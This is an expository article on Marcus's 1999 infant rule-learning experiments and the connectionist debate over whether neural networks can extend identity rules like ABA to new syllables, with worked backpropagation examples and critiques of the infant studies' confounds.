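# The Marcus (1999) rule-learning experiments and the dispute over what neural networks can learn

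## Infants, networks and rules before 1998

"Ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" share no syllables, but a listener hears the same pattern in both, because the third syllable repeats the first. Psychologists write this pattern as ABA, while "ga ti ti" is ABB and "ga ga ti" is AAB. In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could recognise such patterns in new syllables, and that a popular kind of neural network could not. They took this as evidence that the mind works with rules. Other researchers have since disputed nearly every part of the claim, from the infants' behaviour to the meaning of the network's failure.

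To see that "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" are alike, a learner must notice that the first and third syllables match in each, and must represent that relation separately from the particular syllables. Remembering "ga ti ga" or knowing which syllables tend to follow "ga" is not enough by itself, because the two sequences have no syllables in common. A rule of this sort is an identity rule. Marcus's wider term is "algebraic rule", an open-ended relation between variables, where a variable is a placeholder that can hold any item and works the same way whatever it holds. Any number can go into y = 2x, including one that nobody has tried before, and any syllable can go into "the third item is the same as the first". The dispute is over whether a mind needs such placeholders or whether something simpler can produce the same behaviour.

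### How a network learns

The simpler thing on offer was a neural network: a set of units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, which is just a number, often between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, positive or negative. A unit adds up the activations that reach it, each multiplied by the weight on its connection:

$$net_i = \sum_j a_j w_{ij}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from $j$ to $i$. If two units, both at 1, feed a third through weights of 0.8 and −0.3, the third receives 0.5. It then applies a threshold or an S-shaped curve to that sum to get its own activation. The weights hold all of the network's knowledge.

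A network learns by changing its weights to reduce error, the gap between its output and the correct output. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 chapter *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* used one of the simplest procedures for this. If an output unit is off and should be on, the procedure raises the weights from all the active input units by a small fixed amount. If the unit is on and should be off, it lowers those weights, and if the output is right, it changes nothing.

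That works for a network with one layer of adjustable weights. Many problems need a further layer of "hidden" units between input and output, and for those there is no correct answer to compare against. The usual solution is gradient descent. It treats the total error $E$ as a quantity that depends on every weight, works out for each weight which direction would lower $E$, and moves the weight a little that way:

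$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ij}} = \eta\, \delta_i\, a_j$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small constant, and $\delta_i$ is unit $i$'s share of the error. For an output unit, $\delta_i$ is the target minus the actual activation, multiplied by the slope of the S-shaped curve at that point. For a hidden unit $j$, it is $\sum_i \delta_i w_{ij}$, again multiplied by the slope. The calculation therefore runs from the output back towards the input, which is why the method is called backpropagation.

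Because $a_j$ is a factor in that formula, the change is 0 whenever the sending unit is at 0, however large the error. If a unit is never active, the weights on its outgoing connections therefore never change. Marcus's 1998 argument starts from this fact.

### Two ways to encode a syllable

Whether a unit is ever active depends on how the modeller turns syllables into numbers. In a one-hot (or localist) code, every syllable has its own unit. In a distributed code, each syllable is a pattern over several units, which usually stand for features of its sound. Three made-up but reasonable features, for example, are whether the consonant is voiced, whether it is made with the tip of the tongue, and whether the vowel is high.

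| Syllable | One-hot code | Distributed code (voiced, tongue tip, high vowel) |
|---|---|---|
| ga | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| ti | 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| de | 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 |

In the one-hot column, any two syllables are equally different. Training on "ga" adjusts the weights from the first unit but leaves those from the third, the unit for "de", unchanged. In the distributed column, "ga" and "de" both begin with a voiced consonant, so some of what the network learns from one carries over to the other. This can help if the shared feature is relevant to the pattern and get in the way if it isn't. Modellers have never settled on one code, and the two kinds are about equally common in the table of models for the ABA task in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019).

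### The simple recurrent network

Syllables in a sequence arrive one at a time, and a plain network has no memory of the previous input. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) added this memory with "context" units that hold a copy of the hidden layer from the previous step. Marcus and colleagues tested this design, called the simple recurrent network (SRN). It processes "ga ti ga" as follows.

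1. The code for "ga" goes onto the input units. The context units start at 0.5, since there is no past yet.
2. Input and context units together activate the hidden units, through weights that training can change.
3. The hidden units activate the output units, and the resulting pattern is the network's prediction of the next syllable.
4. The next syllable arrives. It is "ti", and "ti" is therefore the correct answer for step 3. Backpropagation adjusts the weights.
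5. Each hidden unit's activation passes to its own context unit through a connection fixed at 1.0, which training does not touch. Then "ti" goes onto the input units and the cycle starts again.

At step $t$, the hidden layer is $h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$ and the prediction is $f(Vh_t)$, where $x_t$ is the input and $W$, $U$ and $V$ are trainable weights. When the network predicts the third syllable, the context units still carry a trace of "ga", so the network contains the information that an ABA rule needs. This does not guarantee that training will teach the network to use that information for a syllable it was not trained on.

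Part of the SRN's appeal was that it needs no teacher, because the next item in the sequence serves as the correct answer. In one of Elman's simulations, the input was a random series of the consonants b, d and g, in which b was always followed by one "a", d by two "i"s and g by three "u"s. Each letter was represented by a distributed code of six features. On a fresh sequence of the same letters, the trained network predicted the vowels well but the consonants badly, since their order was random. It did predict *that* a consonant was due, because it had learned how many vowels to expect. Elman noted that a network without context units could have learned which letter tends to follow which, but no pattern longer than two letters.

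In another simulation, Elman trained an SRN on 10,000 two- and three-word sentences made from 29 English words. Each word had a one-hot code that carried no information about its meaning or part of speech. After six passes through the sentences, Elman averaged the hidden-layer activity for each word and sorted the averages by similarity. Nouns and verbs formed separate groups, and the nouns split further into animate and inanimate. Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging can produce some of this grouping without any learning, so the individual cases need checking too. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already shown that an SRN could learn to recognise the strings of a small artificial grammar perfectly. These results made it reasonable to take the SRN seriously as a model of how children pick up structure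 from what they hear. But every word in Elman's sentence simulation had occurred in training, so it does not show how an SRN would handle a new word.

### Rules or connections

By this time psychologists and linguists had been arguing for some years about whether networks could do without rules, beginning with the English past tense. Children first use a few past forms, such as "came", "got" and "went", which are mostly irregular and mostly correct. Later they produce "comed" or "camed", and if an experimenter invents a verb "rick", they will say "ricked". Later still the correct irregular forms return, and children use them alongside the regular ending. The traditional explanation was that in the middle stage the child has discovered a rule, "add -ed", and applies it too widely.

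Rumelhart and McClelland built a network with one set of units for the sound features of the verb stem, another for those of the past form, and adjustable connections between them. No unit stood for a rule or a word. After training, the model produced regular and irregular past tenses, gave past forms for verbs it had not met, and went through something like the children's stages. They used a honeycomb as a comparison, an idea they took from Elizabeth Bates. A rule describes the honeycomb's shape, but the wax balls that press against one another contain no statement of the rule. They expected two objections. The first, which Marcus would later press, was that networks lack the power for some operations that explicit rules handle easily. They called this "simply mistaken". The second was that the details of language acquisition favour rules, and the chapter was their answer to it.

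The model was based on connectionism, the view that cognition is best explained by networks of simple units with learned weights. In a detailed critique of the model, *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince argued, among other things, that it cannot represent certain words, that it can learn rules found in no human language, and that it fails at the past tense itself. They also distinguished two claims that people tended to treat as one. Implementational connectionism holds that networks carry out rules, much as circuits carry out a program. In eliminative connectionism, networks replace rules, and a rule is at best a rough summary of what the network does. Pinker and Prince pointed out that the eliminative claim is radical, since nobody calls a program an approximate description of a computer. Their case against this model is strong, but it is weaker against networks in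 general, because the model had a single layer of adjustable weights and an unusual code for sounds, and later modellers could change both.

The past-tense debate was never settled. McClelland and Patterson argued that a rule applying to anything identified as a verb stem should be acquired suddenly and apply regardless of the verb's sound or meaning, whereas a network should learn gradually and be sensitive to both. They read the evidence as favouring the network. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it "not clear who 'won'".

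Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument, also in 1988, which Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) present as a dilemma in *From Frege to ChatGPT*. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. It follows naturally if thoughts have parts that the mind can recombine. A network without such parts has to handle each sentence separately, so it could understand one and not the other. If somebody did build a systematic network, they argued, it would merely implement a symbol system, and psychologists would learn only about the hardware from it, not about the mind.

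David Chalmers replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also rule out systematicity in networks that implement a symbol system, which everyone agrees are possible. Robert Hadley noted that a programmer could make a symbol system unsystematic too, so symbols alone do not guarantee systematicity. Paul Smolensky designed networks with internal parts that were not simply copies of the classical ones. Chalmers's point seems decisive against the claim that no network could be systematic, but it leaves open whether an ordinary network, trained in the ordinary way, will become so. Experiments can test this, and syllable sequences such as "ga ti ga" provide a very small test.

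### Learning by counting

Meanwhile evidence was arriving that infants are good at the kind of learning networks do. Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so an infant has to find the boundaries some other way. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport proposed that infants use transitional probability, the chance that one syllable follows another:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{\text{number of times } XY \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times } X \text{ occurs}}$$

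Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made from four invented words, "tupiro", "golabu", "bidaku" and "padoti". Each word occurred 45 times, in random order, without pauses and never twice in a row. The transitional probability, which is the probability that one syllable follows another, dropped at the word boundaries. Within "bidaku", "da" always followed "bi", so the transitional probability was 1. Each of the other three words followed "bidaku" about 15 times, so the probability of "pa" after "ku" was about 15/45, or 0.33.

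The infants listened longer to scrambled syllables than to the words, 8.85 seconds against 7.97. A harder experiment used a similar set of words and compared them with "part-words" such as "pigola", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of the next. The infants had heard the part-words too, but less often than the words. They again listened longer to the less familiar strings, 7.60 seconds against 6.77. Both differences were under a second, and each experiment tested 24 infants. The part-words were also both rarer and less predictable than the words, so either property could explain the result. The same group's follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, identified transitional probability as the statistic the infants used, though Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, add that learners can use plain frequency too.

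Psychologists call this statistical learning, which means picking up regularities from exposure alone, without reward or correction. Networks are well suited to it, and Elman's word network had come close to the true probabilities of the next word. But the 1996 experiments, as Aslin and Saffran say, tested memory for particular items. An infant who has heard only sequences like "ga ti ga" has never heard "wo fe", "fe wo" or "fe fe", so transitional probabilities between syllables cannot distinguish "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe".

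### What looking time can show

Infants cannot say whether they have noticed a pattern, so all of this evidence rests on how long they look. In the head-turn preference procedure, which Saffran's group used, the infant sits on a parent's lap between two side lights, each with a loudspeaker. After the familiarisation speech, one light blinks. When the infant turns to it, the nearby speaker repeats a test string until the infant looks away for two seconds or 15 seconds have passed. The parent wears headphones playing masking music to avoid influencing the infant. In the first of the 1996 experiments, "tupiro" was a word and "dapiku" was not for half the infants, and the reverse was true for the other half. The second experiment used the same kind of swap with other words. This design meant that a general preference for the sound of one string could not produce the result. If looking times still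 differ between familiar and unfamiliar strings, the infants must have learned something that distinguishes the two.

Infants are usually expected to look longer at what is new. Animals and infants respond less and less to a repeated stimulus (habituation), and their response recovers when the stimulus changes (dishabituation). *Novelty, attention, and challenges for developmental psychology* traces the infant work back to Robert Fantz, who showed that infants' attention to a repeated picture falls relative to a new one. In a pattern-learning experiment, the corresponding result is a novelty preference, in which infants listen longer to sequences that break the familiar pattern.

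Sometimes infants prefer the familiar instead. The standard explanation is a model by Hunter and Ames, in which infants keep attending to a stimulus while they are still taking it in, and turn to something new once they have little left to learn from it. According to *ManyBabies 5*, the plan for a large multi-laboratory test of the model, the switch should come sooner with longer familiarisation, in older infants and for easier material. The plan also describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding the switch and others finding little sign of it.

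This makes the method's results hard to interpret. A preference in either direction can count as learning, and unless the researchers predict the direction beforehand, either result fits the model. A null result is also ambiguous, because the infants may have learned nothing or may be passing from one preference to the other, although *Making Sense of Infant Familiarity and Novelty Responses to Words* suggests that any such neutral period is probably very brief. The infants' behaviour is also only loosely related to what they have learned. In the simulations of *A computational model to investigate assumptions in the headturn preference procedure*, a very short attention span could hide a real difference in what the simulated infant had learned, and the experimenter's criterion for what counts as a look could mask or enlarge a preference.

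## The 1998 argument: why a network trained on some items fails on others

Shortly before the infant results appeared, Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that people easily extend relationships to new items in ways that popular networks like Elman's could not. For example, people told "if glork then frum" and "glork" conclude "frum", although they have never met either word. Marcus argued that, because of the way these networks learn, they could extend such relationships only to items whose features had all appeared in training. Eliminative connectionists hoped such networks could replace rules, and Marcus concluded that they could not.

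The argument concerns what Marcus called universally quantified one-to-one mappings, relationships that hold for every item in a class and give each item its own answer. Copying, or f(x) = x, is the simplest, and adding "-ing" to a verb is another. Sorting numbers into odd and even is not one, because many numbers share each answer. A network can often sort a new item correctly by treating it like a familiar one. That doesn't work in a one-to-one mapping, where a new item needs a new answer. For example, the child of a Mr. Bfltspk has the surname Bfltspk, not one the learner already knows. Completing an ABA sequence is also copying, because the last syllable repeats the first.

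An 8-bit chip can copy 11111111 even if it has never held a string ending in 1, because its copy instruction treats every bit the same way. Marcus asked whether a network could learn to do this from examples.

### Inside and outside the training space

Marcus treated each input as a list of features, each with two possible values. An input lies inside the training space if all its feature values, such as "the last digit is 1", occurred somewhere in training, even if that combination never did. It lies outside if any of them did not occur in training.

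Suppose a network trains on 101 and 011. The string 111 is new, but it lies inside the training space because every position has been 1 in at least one training string. The string 110 lies outside because the last digit was never 0.

Whether a new syllable falls inside the training space depends on how syllables are coded as well as on the training examples. In a one-hot code, every new syllable falls outside because it brings a new feature value, but in a distributed code it may fall inside as a new combination of familiar features. Marcus claimed that networks cannot extend one-to-one mappings beyond the training space, and left open how well they generalise inside it.

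### Copying 1111

The smallest example comes from a later book chapter, Marcus's *Relations between Variables* (2003). A network learns to copy 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and then receives 1111. The training strings are even binary numbers, so they all end in 0. Marcus reports that people answer 1111 and that the network generally outputs 1110.

A network without a hidden layer is enough to show why. It has four input units, four output units, and a weight $w_{ij}$ from each input $j$ to each output $i$. Each output also has a bias, which works like a weight from an extra input that is always 1. For an output unit, the backpropagation rule, which Marcus (2003), in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, also sets out, becomes

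$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i - o_i)\,o_i(1 - o_i)\,x_j$$

Here $t_i$ is the target, $o_i$ is the actual output and $x_j$ is the input.

The fourth input is 0 in every training string, so $x_4 = 0$ and the weights leaving that unit never change. Marcus called this input independence. The fourth output always has a target of 0 and an activation above 0, so its error is negative. At every step, its bias and its weights from the active inputs fall. The other outputs do not appear in its formula, so their success at copying has no effect on it. This is output independence, and Marcus called the two together training independence.

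Suppose that all weights and biases start at 0, which gives every output an activation of 0.5, and that the learning rate is 0.5. After the first string, 1010, the bias of the fourth output changes by

$$0.5 \times (0 - 0.5) \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) \times 1 = -0.0625$$

The weights to that output from the first and third inputs fall by the same amount. One pass through the four strings has these effects on the fourth output:

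| Training string | Fourth output before the change | Change in its bias | Inputs whose weights fall equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 0.500 | −0.0625 | 1 and 3 |
| 0100 | 0.484 | −0.0605 | 2 |
| 1110 | 0.423 | −0.0517 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0000 | 0.456 | −0.0566 | none |

If the network now receives 1111, the fourth output has an activation of 0.36. The same arithmetic gives 0.56, 0.53 and 0.56 for the first three outputs, which sometimes had a target of 1. The four activations already round to 1110.

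Further training cannot correct this. The weights from the fourth input are still 0, so 1111 and 1110 have the same effect on the network, and it has learned to answer 1110 with 1110. To copy the last digit, the network would need a bias of roughly −5 and a weight of roughly +10 from the fourth input to the fourth output, which would keep the output near 0 when the input is off and near 1 when it is on. The first three outputs can learn weights of this kind because their inputs vary.

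In practice modellers start with small random weights, so the untrained connections add a little noise. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran a five-digit version, also without a hidden layer, 100 times from random starting weights. On average the network copied all 16 even numbers correctly and 12% of the odd ones. They attributed the failures to the untrained weights, and the few successes probably came from lucky starting values.

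A hidden layer makes the outputs less independent, because they all influence the weights between the inputs and the hidden units. Marcus accepted this in the later chapter, but pointed out that each output must still learn its own connections from the hidden units. For the last output, the weights on those connections only fall during training. With the usual S-shaped activation function, hidden activations are never negative, so once the weights and the bias have dropped below 0, no input can raise that output above one half.

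### Completing "wo fe ..."

With a one-hot code, a new syllable presents the same problem as the last digit. Suppose a simple recurrent network has learned from ABA sequences such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and then receives "wo fe". The input units for "wo" and "fe" were never active in training, so their outgoing weights still have their random starting values, and the hidden layer receives an arbitrary pattern. The output unit for "wo" had a target of 0 at every step, so training only lowered its bias and its weights from the hidden units, and it stays off. The context units carry a trace of "wo", but training never linked that trace to the output "wo".

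The infants had an easier task, since they only had to react differently to "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". This doesn't help the network, because its output units for "wo" and "fe" have had identical training, with a target of 0 every time. Any difference in its error on the two sequences therefore comes from the random starting weights. Alhama and Zuidema note that Marcus and colleagues were applying the 1998 argument to a new case in 1999, when they blamed their network's failure on its lack of variables.

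### Marcus's simulations

Marcus checked the reasoning on larger networks. One had ten input, ten hidden and ten output units. When he trained it on all 1,024 ten-digit binary strings, it learned to copy them. When he trained it only on those for even numbers and then gave it a string of 1s, it put a 0 in the last place. He varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples, but the network still failed on odd numbers.

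Marcus also trained a simple recurrent network, with 13 input units, 13 output units, 40 hidden units and 40 context units, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". People tend to complete "a blicket is a ..." with "blicket", but the network never did. Depending on its random starting weights, it either activated "rose" or "tulip" or activated no word strongly. Marcus gives few figures for these runs, but their outcome is what the equations predict.

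In one case, a network seemed to generalise correctly to a new word. Marcus trained it on "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan" and the same two sentences about Bill, then gave it "John blickets ...". It activated both "Mary" and "Susan" to about 0.70. But when he trained it further on "John blickets Susan" alone, the activation of "Susan" rose and that of "Mary" fell, whereas a person who hears that sentence becomes no less willing to accept "John blickets Mary". Marcus concluded that the network had been right for the wrong reason. The comparison is not quite fair, because the network's outputs estimate which word will come next, and "Mary" really had become less likely. A person could lower that estimate and still find "John blickets Mary" grammatical.

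Elman replied the same year, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, with a simulation that also relied on similarity between words. The training set had 1,000 sentences, and "boy" appeared in some of them but never as a direct object. After 10,000 training steps, the network predicted "boy" as a possible ending for "the girl talks to ...", because "boy" had occurred in many of the same contexts as other words for people. The prediction faded with much more training. Predicting "boy" in a new position is a real generalisation, and children need to make such generalisations because they cannot hear every word in every position. Marcus answered that the result was irrelevant, because "boy" lay inside the training space and the mapping was not one-to-one. Several words can follow "talks to", while only "blicket" completes "a blicket is a ...".

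### Is 1110 a mistake?

No rule of logic makes 1111 the correct answer. Marcus made this point himself by asking what goes with 7, given the pairs 2→2, 4→4, 6→6 and 8→8. People would say 7, but the rule "copy even numbers and subtract one from odd numbers" fits the pairs just as well and gives 6. In the copying task, the last digit of the output was 0 in every training example, so 1110 is a reasonable extension of the data. Marcus agreed that the network was not "wrong" in any absolute sense. He objected that its answer differs from the one people reliably give, which makes it a poor model of people.

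That answer depends on the evidence about people, which is weak for the copying task because Marcus cites only "informal testing" of adults and gives no numbers. The result is still easy to believe, and he also cites a 1997 study by DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel in which people extended linear, exponential and quadratic functions beyond the range they had practised, but a network did not do so adequately.

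But people do not always generalise this freely. Marcus's later chapter describes an experiment in which Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan secretly altered the feedback that people received when they pointed at one or two targets with a computer mouse. People corrected their aim most at those targets, and the correction faded rapidly with distance. Marcus wrote that a network with training independence may be the better model for tasks like this.

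Mitchell and Bowers explain why people find 1111 so obvious. People recognise a 1 in the last place as the same symbol as a 1 in the first, and they can see that the places in the input line up with the places in the output. The fully connected network has neither piece of information, so copying is just one of many possible one-to-one mappings between its input and output units. Mitchell and Bowers imagine a disguised version of the task, with different arbitrary symbols at each position and the output order shuffled, so that "!h\*7@" might become "8j?:y". They expect that people would find it much harder to guess the output for an unseen symbol. They did not test this, but it is plausible, and it suggests that the network fails partly because the modeller left out information that people have. Marcus could accept that, since his point was that ordinary training does not supply this information.

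Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) report in *Extrapolation in NLP* that many readers ridiculed the task when Marcus used it again in 2018. They suggest that people dismissed it partly because such problems have no unique solution in general. But they argue that the difficulty is common in machine learning, because new data often vary in ways that the training data did not.

### What the argument assumes

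The derivation holds for a fixed input code, and a different code can change the result. Mitchell and colleagues solved the even-and-odd task by representing the digit 0 as 1 and the digit 1 as 0. The last input was then always active in training, so its weights could change. They called this "a cheap hack" because it works only if a single digit is constant. Their network also had no biases, which matters when an input is constant. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) proves, for networks that learn a linear function, that the weights from a frozen input receive the same gradient as the bias, so training cannot separate their effects.

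A network can also represent the whole number as the activation of one unit. Copying the number then requires only one weight of 1.0 and a linear output. Marcus agreed that this works, but said that such a unit is a variable whose current value is its activation. The method also depends on the output being linear. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), networks with S-shaped activation functions learned to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, but their errors grew rapidly outside that range.

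Marcus expected most critics to propose distributed codes, and gave two reasons why these would not be a general solution. First, new items often contain new features, whatever the code. Second, overlapping codes cannot always represent several answers at once. Suppose a network must name Penny's children, and the code for Arthur is units 1 and 2, for Victoria 3 and 4, for Penny 1 and 3, and for Mike 2 and 4. "Arthur and Victoria" activates all four units, and so does "Penny and Mike". This ambiguity is a serious problem for a network that must predict every possible next word, but it matters less for ABA sequences, in which the third syllable has only one correct value.

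The argument also depends on each connection having its own weight. A convolutional network, common in image recognition, uses the same small set of weights at every position, so whatever it learns about the third digit also applies to the fourth. With this one change, Mitchell and Bowers's network copied 100% of the odd numbers. In 1998, Marcus had answered a similar proposal, in which a single input unit and a single output unit would process one digit at a time. He said that it merely implemented the instruction "copy each bit", and that the device for moving along the string accounted for most of the solution. A convolutional layer needs no such device because it processes all the positions at once, but its designer has still decided in advance to treat every position the same way. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus acknowledged that any number of solutions "can be hacked together"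 for this task, and said that he used it only as a simple illustration of a wider problem.

Finally, the networks in the derivation have no earlier training, and Marcus tested whether such training would help. He trained the ten-digit network to copy strings in which every digit varied, including the last, and then to reverse strings, using only even numbers. It did not reverse odd numbers correctly. Similarly, a recurrent network trained on "the bee sniffs the blicket" still could not complete "a blicket is a ...". Activating a unit in one task was therefore not enough to make the network generalize in another.

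Elman agreed it was "perfectly true" that a network cannot generalise to an input dimension it has never used, but he thought this entirely appropriate. He gave the examples of cats that Blakemore and Cooper raised without horizontal stripes, which did not develop neurons that respond to them, and of people, who cannot see infrared light. He added that infants have far more experience than a network, so a stimulus that is new in an experiment may be made of features they already know well. The cats are a weak comparison, because someone who copies 1111 can see the last digit. The point about experience is stronger, because Marcus's controls gave each network one earlier task, whereas a seven-month-old has been listening to speech for months. Other connectionists soon added that the overlap a network needs between trained and new items could be in its learned internal patterns, even if the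 inputs have nothing in common.

Marcus limited his argument to networks that train each connection independently. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) later made the role of the encoding and the training procedure precise in a theorem. Marcus said that the networks he criticized could represent copying if someone set their weights by hand, and that existing networks with explicit variables could extend it to new items. He hoped to revive interest in implementational connectionism. But he also drew a much broader conclusion, that only a system with innate machinery for manipulating symbols can extend relationships like copying to any item. The equations explain only why one family of networks fails. For the broader conclusion, Marcus relied on there being "no evidence" that a learning algorithm could succeed without presupposing variables.

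## The 1999 experiments with infants and networks

Marcus's informal copying tests used adults, who have been to school and know what copying is. The same ability would be harder to attribute to teaching in infants, who have had no such lessons. *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues, 1999), a short article in *Science*, describes three experiments that looked for it in infants and, much more briefly, some network simulations.

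Earlier infant studies had always left room for a statistical explanation. In one, infants who were used to two-syllable words paid more attention to a three-syllable one. They may have learned a rule about length, but a device that tracked the average number of syllables would react the same way. In another, Gómez and Gerken played infants strings such as VOT-PEL-JIC from an artificial grammar, and the infants could then tell new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. But the new strings used the old words, so the infants could have noticed when an ungrammatical string contained a pair, such as VOT followed by TAM, that had never occurred in training. Marcus and colleagues ruled out both explanations by giving all their sequences the same length and using only new syllables at test.

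Arthur Reber had already changed the vocabulary between training and test in a 1969 study of adults, and Gómez and Gerken had done the same with eleven-month-olds. The 1999 experiments used younger infants and simpler patterns, and the second and third also controlled the sounds of the syllables more carefully.

### The first experiment

The researchers randomly assigned 16 infants, with a mean age of just under seven months, to hear either ABA or ABB sequences. Four syllables served as A and four others as B, which gives 16 combinations. Each infant heard every combination three times in random order, with a quarter of a second between syllables and one second between sequences. The recording lasted two minutes, or three for the first six infants. A speech synthesiser produced the syllables, so a speaker's intonation could not reveal the pattern.

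The second and third experiments followed the same plan with different syllables:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiments 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Syllables used as A | ga, li, ni, ta | le, wi, ji, de |
| Syllables used as B | ti, na, gi, la | di, je, li, we |
| New pairs at test | wo–fe, de–ko | ba–po, ko–ga |
| Patterns compared | ABA and ABB | ABA and ABB in Experiment 2, AAB and ABB in Experiment 3 |

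In the first experiment, Marcus and colleagues used the same head-turn procedure as Saffran's group. During familiarisation, the speech came from both side speakers while a light flashed in the centre. The test had 12 trials, three each for "wo fe wo", "de ko de", "wo fe fe" and "de ko ko", with a single sequence repeating on each trial.

As in the 1996 experiments, test items that were consistent for one group were inconsistent for the other. For example, "wo fe wo" was consistent for infants who had heard ABA but inconsistent for those who had heard ABB. If infants simply liked ABB sequences, the ABA group would show a larger preference for inconsistent items than the ABB group. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three experiments, so they combined the groups.

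The infants listened longer to the inconsistent sequences every time:

| Experiment | Consistent (seconds) | Inconsistent (seconds) | Difference (seconds) | Infants who listened longer to inconsistent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 7.35 | 1.75 | 15 of 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 2.1 | 16 of 16 |

If each infant were equally likely to favour the consistent or the inconsistent items, 15 or more out of 16 would favour the inconsistent ones in only about one in 3,900 experiments. Luck is therefore a very poor explanation for three such results in a row. The article also gives a preference for inconsistent items as the expected outcome, and Saffran's group had found the same preference with the same procedure.

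The effects Marcus and colleagues reported are surprisingly large, two to three times the size of those in the 1996 experiments by Saffran's group, in which older infants only had to recognise strings of syllables they had already heard. The samples were also small. An infant needed to complete just four of the 12 test trials to be included, so some infants' averages may be based on very few trials, and the paper does not report how many infants were excluded for fussing. Two much larger replications, the second being *ManyBabies 3* (2026), have since found no effect.

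### Why one experiment was not enough

The new syllables are enough to rule out both transitional probabilities and simple memory as explanations. An infant who compared each test sequence with a memorised list would find neither "wo fe wo" nor "wo fe fe" on it.

The sounds within the syllables were a bigger problem. A consonant is voiced if the vocal cords vibrate while the speaker makes it, as they do for "g", "l", "n", "w" and "d" but not for "t", "f" and "k". Three of the ABA sequences in Experiment 1, "ga ti ga", "li ti li" and "ni ti ni", go from voiced to unvoiced and back. So do "wo fe wo" and "de ko de". An infant could therefore learn to expect a voiced consonant after a voiced one and an unvoiced one, and be surprised by "wo fe fe" without noticing that any syllable had repeated.

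Alhama and Zuidema describe this voicing pattern as present throughout the stimuli, but in the syllable lists it appears in only three of the 16 ABA training sequences, so it would have been a weak cue. The precaution was still sensible, because Peter Eimas and colleagues had found that infants are sensitive to voicing from their first months.

In Experiment 2, every familiarisation syllable began with a voiced consonant, while each new pair at test had one voiced and one unvoiced consonant. The infants therefore could not learn from familiarisation where an unvoiced consonant should come. Marcus and colleagues applied the same principle to the other phonetic features that differed between the test syllables. Fifteen of the 16 infants again listened longer to the inconsistent sequences.

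This control works for features with two values but is less reliable for features that vary by degree. The tongue is higher for "i" than for "e", and higher for "o" than for "a". It therefore rises and then falls across the vowels of "le di le", as it does in "ba po ba", whereas in "ba po po" it rises and stays up. Half of the training sequences in Experiment 2 have this kind of change in vowel height. Infants could have used the rise and fall to tell the patterns apart in both later experiments. The results do not show that they did, but Michiro Negishi soon gave a network vowel heights as continuous numbers, and it made larger errors on the inconsistent items.

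The first two experiments also allowed another shortcut. ABB sequences contain a doubled syllable, such as "ti ti", and ABA sequences do not, so infants could have passed both tests by noticing whether there was a doubled syllable, without learning anything about its position. An anonymous reviewer suggested comparing AAB with ABB, since both contain one. Marcus and colleagues did this in Experiment 3, with the vocabulary from Experiment 2, and all 16 infants preferred the inconsistent sequences. In a letter printed alongside Seidenberg and Elman's *Networks are not 'hidden rules'* (1999), Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin called this the "most persuasive demonstration" of the three, though they believed that statistical learning could explain all the results.

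### Which rules fit the results

Infants could have succeeded in every experiment, including Experiment 3, while ignoring the first syllable. ABB ends in two matching syllables, whereas AAB and ABA both end in two different ones. Elman soon argued for a similar explanation.

Marcus and colleagues mentioned this possibility in a note. They replied that infants who listened only to the last two syllables could not have succeeded in the 1996 experiments by Saffran's group. This reply is weak because infants who can follow a whole stream of speech need not do so when the end of each sequence is enough. Saffran's infants heard continuous speech, whereas the sequences in Marcus's experiment had a one-second silence after every third syllable, and the last syllables before a silence may be easier to notice. The two groups also tested different infants, of different ages.

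Alhama and Zuidema listed rules that the infants could have extracted. The table below includes most of these rules and adds transitional probability and the full pattern. "Yes" means that an infant who tracked only that property could tell the two patterns in the experiment apart.

| What the infant tracks | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often one syllable follows another | no | no | no |
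| That there are three syllables | no | no | no |
| The order of voiced and unvoiced consonants | yes | no | no |
| Whether there is a doubled syllable | yes | yes | no |
| Whether the first and third syllables match | yes | yes | no |
| Whether the first and second syllables match | no | no | yes |
| Whether the second and third syllables match | yes | yes | yes |
| The full pattern of all three syllables | yes | yes | yes |

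Marcus and colleagues judged explanations by whether they covered all three experiments. That is reasonable, since one explanation is simpler than three, but each experiment tested a separate group of infants. The results don't rule out the possibility that the infants in Experiments 1 and 2 compared the first and third syllables, for instance, while those in Experiment 3 compared the first and second.

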